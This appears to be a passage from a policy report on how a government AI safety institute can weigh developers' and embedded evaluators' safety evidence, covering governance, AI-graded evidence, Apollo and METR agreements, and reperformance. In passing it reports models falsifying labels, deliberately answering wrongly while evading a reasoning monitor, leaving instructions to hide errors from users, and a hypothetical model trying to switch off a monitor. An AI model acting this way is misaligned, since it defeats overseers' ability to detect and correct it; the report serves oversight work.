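OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists a temporary halt in AI training, stronger security and organisational changes among the results. An institute could verify the security changes by asking to see the connection test that staff now run before each evaluation.

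### Who can overrule the evaluators

Evaluators' objectivity depends heavily on what happens after they report a result that would delay a launch. At OpenAI, test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff that recommends what safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the executives who decide on launches also appoint the panel's members for one-year terms, and they can reject its recommendations or make decisions without the panel. Only the board can overrule them.

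Anthropic gives more authority to a single officer. Under its 2025 policy, which it rewrote in February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model had reached a threshold. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic has also asked its own staff to argue against its conclusions. Its Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote a separate review of the 2025 pilot sabotage report, which the company published. Internal reviewers know where to look for problems, but they work for the same chief executive as the colleagues they criticise.

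Google DeepMind's policy is less definite. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework lists three internal councils that might approve the response to a dangerous capability, but does not specify which would make the final decision.

This vagueness is common. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' policies and found that most were unclear about who could make or veto the final decision. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was 0%, and only Anthropic, at 75%, described such a post in detail. Seven of the 12 scored 0% on involving internal auditors. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every point would have scored 75% for governance, while the median company scored 20%. That gap was wider than for any other part of the policies, even though governance needs no new science and other industries have worked on it for decades.

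A developer's policy shows who is allowed to overrule its evaluators. To learn what happens in practice, an institute could ask the developer when its evaluators and executives have disagreed and how each disagreement ended. If the developer reports no disagreements over ten major releases, either its executives defer to the evaluators or its evaluators have learned not to object, and interviews with former staff might show which.

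Pay can weaken objectivity even when nobody interferes. A bonus that depends on the launch date rewards an evaluator for finishing quickly and finding little, and an institute can ask to see the bonus criteria. Shares are a harder problem, because staff who own them gain from a successful launch however their bonuses are set. This concern was relevant in November 2026, when Anthropic was preparing what could be the biggest initial public offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A developer could reduce the problem by having people without a stake in the release approve the most important findings.

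California has improved protection for dissenters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended whistleblower protection as part of a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53, enacted a few months later, protects employees who handle the most serious safety risks from retaliation by the developer when they report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The protection may not cover an evaluator who merely thinks that a test ended too early, although an institute would most like to hear modest doubts of this kind.

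Finally, an institute should ask whether the people who built a safeguard also tested it. Builders tend to try the attacks they had in mind when they designed it. Even if both teams count honestly, a filter might block 990 of its builders' 1,000 dangerous requests but only 900 of another team's 1,000, letting through ten times as many.

An outsider could answer these questions only in part in November 2026:

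| Question | Record that would answer it | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| Do the testers know the subject? | Names and experience of those who wrote and graded each test | Little |
| Do their predictions hold up? | Dated forecasts set beside later measurements | Some, from successive system cards and outside studies |
| Did they elicit the model's best performance? | Scores at several budgets, with the prompts and tools used | Some settings |
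| Was the environment as described? | Connection tests and network logs | Usually nothing, unless the developer reports an incident |
| Who can overrule a finding? | The policy and a record of disagreements | The policy |
| Does pay depend on launches? | Bonus criteria and shareholdings | Almost nothing |
| Can staff dissent safely? | Complaints made and what followed | The law and some company rules |
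| Did the builders test their own safeguard? | A list of who did each test | Outside testers, when the card names them |

### Evidence that the developer's own models helped to produce

Many of the judgments in a safety report now come from AI systems. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy) and is unrelated to the similarly named access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where it "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

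Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that no area it measured had reached AL5. It based these findings on internal records, including Slack messages, which its own models rated. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

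Small errors at the boundary between two levels could change the figure considerably. Suppose that, of 1,000 pieces of work, 200 belong at AL4, 700 at AL3 and 100 at lower levels. If the grader promotes 10% of the AL3 work to AL4 and demotes 5% of the AL4 work, it will report 260 pieces at AL4, or 26% instead of the true 20%. It is hard to guess which way any such error would go, because Anthropic has reasons to want a high figure (to impress investors) and a low one (to reassure governments).

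Human spot checks could find this error. Experts would rate a random sample of 200 pieces without seeing the grader's labels. In the example, they would disagree with the grader on about 16, and the grader's label would be too high in about 14 of those. At least two experts should rate each piece, because if they disagree with each other at least as often as with the grader, the problem may be a vague scale. Spot checks would not show whether the records were representative. Work that people discuss in person leaves fewer Slack messages, so the records would underrepresent it however carefully experts rated them.

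Grading is riskier when the grader resembles the model it grades. Models from one company may learn from much of the same data and similar feedback, so they can have the same blind spots. For example, a model might learn to attach a warning to a dangerous answer, while the grader learns that answers with warnings are safe. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's November paper describes AI graders making this mistake and favouring longer answers and models from their own company. When the grader and the model share blind spots, the grader is most likely to miss dangerous answers in the areas where the model's training failed.

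Shared blind spots also reduce the value of adding another grader. Suppose one grader misses 100 of 1,000 harmful answers. Another grader with the same skill but unrelated errors would catch 90 of those 100, whereas one from the same model family as the first might catch only 50. These two possible additions would look equally accurate when tested separately. A grader from another company should help, though perhaps less than hoped, since most large models learn from overlapping text. The developer might also hesitate to send dangerous transcripts to a competitor.

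How well an AI can grade depends on the task. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced TASTE, a benchmark of how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. The model Anthropic tested agreed with experienced human researchers in 60% of cases. If the task was to choose the better of two proposals, guessing would produce 50% agreement. Marking multiple-choice answers is much easier to automate. An institute should therefore ask for evidence that the grader is accurate at the kind of judgment it was used for.

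People may check only a very small share of the work. According to Mint, one of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious reach a human. Reviewing those 50 helps catch the worst cases, but reviewers learn little from them about what the system misses. To measure that, they would have to read a large random sample of the other transcripts. If one in 1,000 of those contained a serious problem, they would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one.

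### What internal teams can do that outsiders cannot

An institute cannot be sure that a developer's internal team is competent or objective. But developers can reasonably argue that ignoring the team's work could make government findings worse, because their staff know the model best and have far more time and computing power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that showing this takes direct evidence from inside the companies.

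A large number of runs can make up for a poor grader. Apollo found falsified labels in 17 of Astra's 10,000 runs. An institute with time for only 500 runs could easily have missed the problem. A developer that did 10,000 runs with a grader that overlooked 30% of such cases would still report about 12, which would be too low but would reveal the problem.

A METR investigation in autumn 2026 supports both the reply and the case for caution. Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews. On 5 November METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

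Anthropic's staff came closer to METR's eventual estimate of the speed-up than many outsiders did. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in September. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A government that had listened only to outside forecasters would have been further from METR's estimate.

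But METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with other internal data. According to KSL, it concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had reported in September that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its pace. These positions are closer than they sound, because METR's figure of 1.9 covers acceleration from every cause, and METR attributes most but not all of it to AI. Still, a competent team with the best access had published a report that was too reassuring, and METR could establish this only because Anthropic let it see the data.

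METR's estimate also has limits. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's caution that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Even the outside check therefore includes model-graded evidence. METR also collected staff opinion, and users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. An institute should not treat that figure as a measurement, because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

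Anthropic also redacted parts of METR's report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Those reasons for not publishing the details are much weaker as reasons to withhold them from an institute that can keep them confidential. With those details, the institute could use the internal team's data without having to adopt the team's conclusion.

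## Outside evaluators chosen or paid by the developer

METR could contradict Anthropic's account of its own progress because METR's staff did not answer to Anthropic's managers. But Anthropic decided what METR could see and redacted parts of what it wrote. Most outside evaluators of frontier AI work under similar limits, and many also depend on the developer for their fee. An institute should treat one of their findings as independent evidence only if the developer had no practical way to change it. The institute has to judge each finding separately, because the developer may have influenced only part of a report.

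### Five ways to influence a report

A developer may hold any of five controls over an outside evaluation:

- **Selection:** it picks the evaluator, or approves each member of the team.
- **Payment:** it pays for the work, or gives the evaluator other business.
- **Scope:** it decides which questions, models and dates the work covers.
- **Access:** it decides which records, systems and staff the evaluator can reach.
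- **Publication:** it can redact, delay or approve the text.

A developer's choice of evaluator can bias the evidence even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten competent firms would each test a model in a different way, and three of their methods would expose a certain fault. A firm chosen at random would have a 30% chance of finding it. A developer that knows the firms' methods can choose one of the other seven firms, and the resulting report will be accurate but will not reveal the fault.

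Of the developer's controls over an evaluation, scope is the easiest for readers to account for, because a report normally states what it covers. Restricted access is harder to notice, since evaluators may not know that a relevant record exists. Payment and publication rights affect what evaluators are willing to write, and the final report seldom shows what they left out.

An evaluator free of all five controls can still depend on the developer's methods. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine how the developer ran its tests and whether its conclusions are well supported, from robustness assessments, which apply independent methods. A confirmatory assessment amounts to a desk review or a reperformance of the developer's test, so it can miss flaws in the test's design.

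### Accenture's work inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic. Six days later the company named the first, Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty's staff will red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. As embedded evaluators, they are meant to observe models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to employees. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

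Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. At $1 billion, Anthropic's share alone would average $200 million a year, about two and a half times the AISI's annual budget. The investment is not a fee, however. Anthropic described its purpose as building capacity for independent evaluation, while Accenture's press release refers more broadly to AI safety.

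Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a larger problem than the fee. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture therefore sells services built on the product that Faculty is to examine, and could lose customers if the report is harsh. On the day of Faculty's appointment, more than 100 researchers published an open letter on what should count as "meaningfully independent". They wrote that evaluators should not belong to frontier AI companies, have other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that the joint business group conflicts with the second condition.

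Accenture has some reasons to be strict. It reports around 9,000 clients and annual revenue of about $70 billion, so it could survive losing Anthropic's business and would suffer if a client discovered that it had covered up a danger. Faculty has also tested models for several leading developers, and few firms have that experience. In response to doubts about accountability, Anthropic says that embedded evaluators "help to make it more verifiable", while the company remains responsible for safety. Anthropic also expects other evaluators to join and describes the deal as non-exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

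One of these evaluators may be METR, which would use its own money. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. An institute cannot wait for an evaluator whom nobody suspects, but it can look for findings on which Accenture and METR agree. Any bias from Accenture's commercial interest in selling Claude would probably differ from any bias at METR from friendships among safety researchers. Their agreement would add much less, though, if both had seen only the records that Anthropic selected.

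### The negotiations over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of these people said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

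The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Possible precautions included having company staff observe the embedded teams and barring embedded evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. Both would protect secrets, but employees may say less to an evaluator while a colleague is watching, and an evaluator with a single client has more to lose by upsetting it.

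Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately characterise all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text and would redact only confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

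Because Anthropic distinguishes between old and new evaluators, an institute would need to know which terms apply to Faculty. A right of approval makes favourable reports less informative even if the company rarely uses it. Suppose evaluators find a serious problem in 30 of 100 assessments, and the developer persuades them to drop or soften half of those findings. Readers then see 85 favourable reports, of which 15 (18%) omit or understate a serious problem. The 15 unfavourable reports remain just as believable, since they appeared against the developer's wishes.

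Evaluators may also hold back without any such clause. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, told Reuters that they stood by their report on the Hugging Face attack, but that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders again had influenced their judgment calls. An institute should therefore ask evaluators what they softened as well as what the company removed.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

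Evaluators inside a company learn a good deal from its employees, so it matters whether employees feel safe talking to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the researchers' accounts. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally and without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She replied that she had once needed access to that inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove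 her access. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said he believed the real reason for his firing was his repeated warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", it said in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR, in a story carried by KJZZ, that the three had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, including continued work with outside evaluators.

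Neither side has published evidence that settles why OpenAI dismissed them. If NPR's paraphrase is accurate, OpenAI's complaint was at least partly about contact with the evaluator. The company may have had good grounds, since an employee who is helping an evaluator can still share a file he shouldn't. For someone relying on evaluators' interviews, the effect on the remaining staff matters more than who was right. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They are not neutral witnesses, but fear would be a natural reaction to the dismissals even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct.

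Such fear could make interviews much less useful. Suppose five of a company's 100 employees know about a fault, and evaluators interview ten of the 100 at random. The evaluators have a 42% chance of interviewing at least one person who knows. If each of those five has only a 50% chance of mentioning the fault when interviewed, the chance of hearing about it falls to 23%. If the company picks the ten, nobody can calculate the chance.

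### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or internal workings of AI models. According to OpenAI's post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, what assessors receive depends on the needs of each evaluation and may include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. The four assignments differ so much that the term "embedded evaluation" is not very useful for describing them.

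| Evaluator | Assignment | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI authorises |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitors | One training run in the first phase |
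| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests after training miss | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings intended mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's first assignment concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI set the scope, but within the chosen run METR would set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors had missed. OpenAI wrote that it "intended" to conduct METR's two assessments and had only preliminarily agreed to the one on monitors.

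Transluce's assignment is closest to a confirmatory assessment, although Transluce could also add its own tests. Goodfire's is the least like an audit. Its researchers specialise in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and OpenAI will use their findings to fix problems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought this resembled contract work. He also mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its autonomy. Even so, an institute should treat a favourable statement from Goodfire about OpenAI's safeguards much as it would treat one from a supplier that had helped to build them.

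### Apollo's terms

Apollo has disclosed enough of its agreement for an outsider to analyse it. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out such subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

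Each of the four claims is that something is absent, or depends on such a claim, and some are harder to check than others. Apollo Research can examine the first by reading training tasks, rewards and transcripts. Before the pilot, Apollo had argued that tests of a finished model are not enough to detect scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers. It said outside evaluators should study the training run or verify the developer's claims about it. Apollo also said it intended to offer such studies, so it had a professional interest in this conclusion. The argument is still sound, because a model that has learned to hide something may behave perfectly in the final test, while the records of its training could show where it was rewarded for hiding.

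The third claim depends on the fourth, because a log with no detected attempts at subversion is weak evidence that none occurred if nobody can detect the reasoning behind them. There is already evidence against the fourth claim. When OpenAI's monitor read only Astra's reasoning, it caught fewer than 11% of the model's deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI had also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for later versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo may be examining models that behave better, but an institute should ask how each claim fits these earlier results.

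For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of changes to the training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. It can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or because of security risks or intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable. This last promise is valuable but hard to enforce, since most unfavourable evidence about a frontier model also contains something commercially sensitive.

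Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detectability. Each will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions that Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to judge them.

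The rule for information from conversations with employees is stricter, and Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the same fact independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that one training task rewarded the model for hiding failed software tests. If Apollo finds that task in the code, it can publish the fact on its own authority. If OpenAI has withheld the task as confidential, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI might confirm the engineer's account, against its own interest. It might also decline, and readers would then learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm a statement, but perhaps not what the statement was.

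The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees misremember things and speak about projects they only half know. But a refusal will be hard to interpret. California sued OpenAI at about the time of the announcement over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control of the company's models, and a company in litigation has reason to sign as few statements as possible, even true ones. An institute should treat a refusal as a reason to look for the underlying record, not as proof that the engineer was right.

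### The criticism that this is not employee-level access

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but critics said the November terms fell well short of it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Korbak said that Altman had overpromised and that the company wanted to "quietly walk back" the promise.

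Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research team. It also reports that OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's work would be less expansive than METR had proposed in October. METR had written that evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is no more neutral than the former employees. However, its main points come from announcements by the evaluators and OpenAI.

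OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can get a company statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

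Both sides may be right about the facts. To estimate how often a model misbehaved in one training run, an evaluator needs the transcripts from that run far more than Slack messages. The missing access weakens Apollo's third claim more, because an incident during internal use may first appear in an engineer's message. Anthropic considered its own Slack messages good enough evidence to help measure how much of its research Claude leads. Without such messages, an evaluator can check the incidents that OpenAI's monitor recorded but has few ways to discover others.

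Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because no law had forced OpenAI to sign them, but concluded that they did not fulfil Altman's pledge. For an institute, the broken promise matters less than the label "embedded" in the title of a report. The institute should ignore that word and base its judgment on the actual terms.

### Three proposals for a standard

Standards are absent partly because they have not been adopted; researchers have proposed several. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September 2026, sets out seven design questions: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. It recommends that assessments cover at least how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. It also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at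 least every quarter.

Apollo's pilot covers much of the material on alignment and monitoring, but it lasts four months and will produce two reports. A developer could change its training methods soon after the evaluators leave, and the reports would still describe the old ones. Continuous evaluation would fix this, but evaluators who spend years in the same office may come to think like the developer's staff. Financial auditors face the same risk, and many countries require the partner in charge of a company's audit to change after some years.

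Escalation rules, which set out whom evaluators may tell if they find something urgent and the company does nothing, deserve more attention than they have received. A quarterly report is too slow if a model is attacking other people's computers. An institute should ask to be one of the permitted recipients, because a confidentiality agreement might otherwise stop evaluators from telling it what they know.

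In Apollo's approach, the evaluator and developer agree on a precise claim, then work out which evidence could support or refute it and what access the evaluator needs. This makes the conclusion easy to interpret, and if the developer refuses access, readers can see which claim lacks evidence. However, the evaluator searches only for problems that someone has described beforehand. A team testing claims about subversion might never have noticed that Anthropic's cyber tests were connected to the internet, because no model had caused that fault.

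The assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* describe how much confidence an audit can justify if the company is careless or dishonest. They range from audits of limited duration to continuous verification. Brundage and colleagues recommended the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The Apollo pilot has deeper access to training records than most earlier work had. But OpenAI selects the models, the staff and some of the evidence, so the pilot could not rule out deception by a determined company. It probably belongs in the lower half of the scale.

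An institute could combine the three proposals, using GovAI's questions as a checklist for the contract, Apollo's method to produce statements precise enough to test, and the levels to avoid claiming more certainty than the arrangement can support. It should hold its own reports to the same requirements. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, proposes disclosure principles for developers, outside firms and government agencies.

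### What the law adds

The broadest commitment in the United States is voluntary. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page with four safety measures. One is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). President Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", but it does not specify how the reviews should work. A company could keep all five controls and still claim to have honoured it. OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord, which is plausible because the Accord requires so little.

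The EU's code of practice is more specific. Its signatories must normally use qualified independent evaluators and explain their choice to the AI Office. The developer still chooses, so this limits its control only slightly, but a regulator who reads the reasons for several choices may notice that one company always picks the same lenient firm. The code's confidentiality exception for outside reports could exclude the passages the AI Office most needs, and the Office would then have to use its power to request information.

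Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern outside evaluators. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state and give people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. Enrolment would give an institute an auditor's name, a record and somewhere to send a complaint, though it would not make the auditor competent. SB 813 would let the state designate private organisations to certify AI systems, and certification would give a developer some protection in lawsuits over harm. Developers would then have a strong reason to look for the least demanding certifier, so the state would have to supervise the certifiers closely.

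Illinois' SB 315 is part of the related debate over whether large developers should be legally required to undergo outside audits. Such a requirement ensures that an audit takes place, but it does little to make the findings independent unless the law also restricts who chooses the auditor, who pays, and who can see the unredacted report. A state could, for example, collect a levy from all large developers and assign auditors by lot, which would remove the developer's control over selection and payment. The state would still need separate rules for scope and access.

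### Judging one report

A hypothetical case shows how an institute could apply all this. An evaluator has worked inside a company for four months under terms like Apollo's. The company logged 60,000 sessions in which its staff used a new model. It gave the evaluator 50,000 and withheld the other 10,000 for security reasons. The evaluator's report contains five findings.

| Finding | Basis | What the institute should do |
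|---|---|---|
| The model tried to switch off a monitor three times | Transcripts the evaluator read | Accept |
| Such attempts are rare, at 3 in 50,000 sessions | The sessions the company supplied, searched with its monitor | Recheck |
| The monitor catches 94% of attempts | 200 attempts the evaluator planted, of which the monitor caught 188 | Recheck |
| No training task rewarded concealment | The company's attestation | Treat as the company's own statement |
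| The overall risk from internal use is low | Evidence the company redacted | Disregard |

The institute can accept the evaluator's finding of three attempts because the evaluator saw the transcripts and the finding embarrasses the company that invited it. Briefly checking the transcripts would guard against a misunderstanding. The institute should treat three as the minimum number of attempts.

The rate needs rechecking because the company chose which sessions to hand over. It withheld 10,000 sessions from sensitive projects, where staff may well have used the model most freely. If those sessions contained 12 more attempts, the true rate would be 15 in 60,000, about four times the reported one. The institute could ask the company to let two people with security clearance read a random sample of the withheld sessions on company premises.

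The rate also depends on what share of attempts the monitor catches. If it catches 94%, three detected attempts suggest that about three took place. If it catches only 11%, as in OpenAI's test of Astra, three detected attempts suggest about 27. The evaluator's 94% figure comes from 200 trials, so, allowing only for chance, the true figure is probably between roughly 90% and 97% for attempts of the same kind. The institute should plant some attempts of its own, designed by people who have not seen the evaluator's, because the model might try a kind of evasion that the evaluator did not test.

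The attestation about training adds no independent evidence, but it is useful because it commits the company to a precise statement. If the company has made that statement to a regulator with the power to fine, it could be fined if the statement is false. If the evaluator had read all the training tasks itself, the institute could have moved this finding up to "recheck" and examined a sample.

The institute should give no weight to the overall conclusion while its evidence is redacted, however distinguished the evaluator. It can ask the company to waive confidentiality so that the evaluator can explain the missing evidence to the institute in private. The AI Office could instead request the documents under Article 91. If the institute gets the evidence, it can judge the conclusion by the same steps it uses for a developer's own report.

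The institute should also ask who was on the team. Apollo Research excludes from an evaluation anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under review, a simple rule that any evaluator could adopt. If the invented evaluator also earned money from selling the company's products, the institute could still accept the three attempts, but it would have more reason to repeat the test of the monitor and to choose the sample of transcripts itself.

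## Checking raw results and repeating part of the work

An institute that rechecks a finding needs the raw results behind it. In the invented biology test, a company reported that its model answered 82 of 200 questions correctly (41%), compared with 55% for biologists. An error could have occurred at any step in producing the 41%, and the institute needs a different record to check each step.

### What belongs in the evidence file

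| Record | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|
| Task set, with reference answers | Wrong reference answers; questions that the model may have seen in training |
| Exact model version | A test of an early checkpoint, or of a version that refuses dangerous questions |
| Prompts | Instructions that confused the model or told it to be brief |
| Harness and its settings | A length limit that cut answers off; broken tools; unintended internet access |
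| Computing budget | Too few attempts, or too little time to reason |
| Every attempt, including discarded ones | Several runs of the test, of which the company reported the most convenient |
| Full transcripts and tool logs | Refusals, cheating and unfinished answers that the score counts as ordinary successes or failures |
| Individual grades and the grader's instructions | Right answers marked wrong, and wrong answers marked right |
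| Analysis code | Arithmetic mistakes; questions dropped from the total |

Developers sometimes have good reasons to discard attempts, such as a server crash. The file should give the reason for each discarded attempt, so that the institute can check whether the discarded attempts had better results than the rest. If the company discarded 20 attempts as technical failures and the model was close to the right answer in 15 of them, the institute should include the 20 attempts in the results.

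The model version matters most if the institute wants to run any tests itself. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can interpret a result better if they know whether the developer tested a specially trained variant. They also want evaluators to keep access to the same model after newer versions replace it, because nobody can repeat a test on a model that the company has withdrawn.

### Three depths of reperformance

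The easiest check is to grade the existing transcripts again, which requires no access to the model. The institute's staff mark each answer without seeing the developer's grade. Logs in a standard format, such as the one used by Inspect, an open-source testing program, save them time. They can find wrong marks, refusals and cheating. According to NIST, CAISI has built AI tools that search transcripts for cheating in tests where a model uses tools to work through a long task.

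In the biology test, the regraders would find the 30 answers that the harness cut off, but could not tell how many the model would have got right. The true score could be from 82 to 112 out of 200, or 41% to 56%. The top of that range is above the biologists' 55%, so regrading would show that the company's evidence does not support its finding, but not that the finding is wrong. Regrading also depends on the transcripts being genuine, complete and from the right model.

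To narrow the range, the institute has to correct the known fault and rerun the tasks with the developer's prompts, harness and budget. In the example, the model got 18 of the 30 right, which put its score at 50%. A rerun can also expose a setting the developer forgot to mention, or a result that does not recur, although the institute has to allow for chance when comparing two scores. However, a faithful rerun repeats every weakness in the test's design, such as the lack of a search engine.

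An institute can look for that weakness by rerunning the same questions with stronger elicitation, such as more attempts, better tools or further training. Suppose the model scores 62% with a search engine and five attempts per question. The company's reported result may be accurate, but it no longer supports the claim that the model is below the threshold. To make the comparison fair, the institute should also let the biologists use a search engine, which might raise their 55% score too.

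Even this leaves some errors undetected. The questions may poorly reflect what an attacker needs, or may have appeared in the model's training data. An independent retest with new questions would address both problems. The model might also have done badly on purpose, or have an ability that none of the institute's techniques brought out.

An institute does not always have to work through all three depths in order. If regrading finds no errors and the score is far below the threshold, a faithful rerun will probably reproduce the developer's number, so the institute would learn more by spending its few days with the model on stronger elicitation.

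### How many transcripts to read

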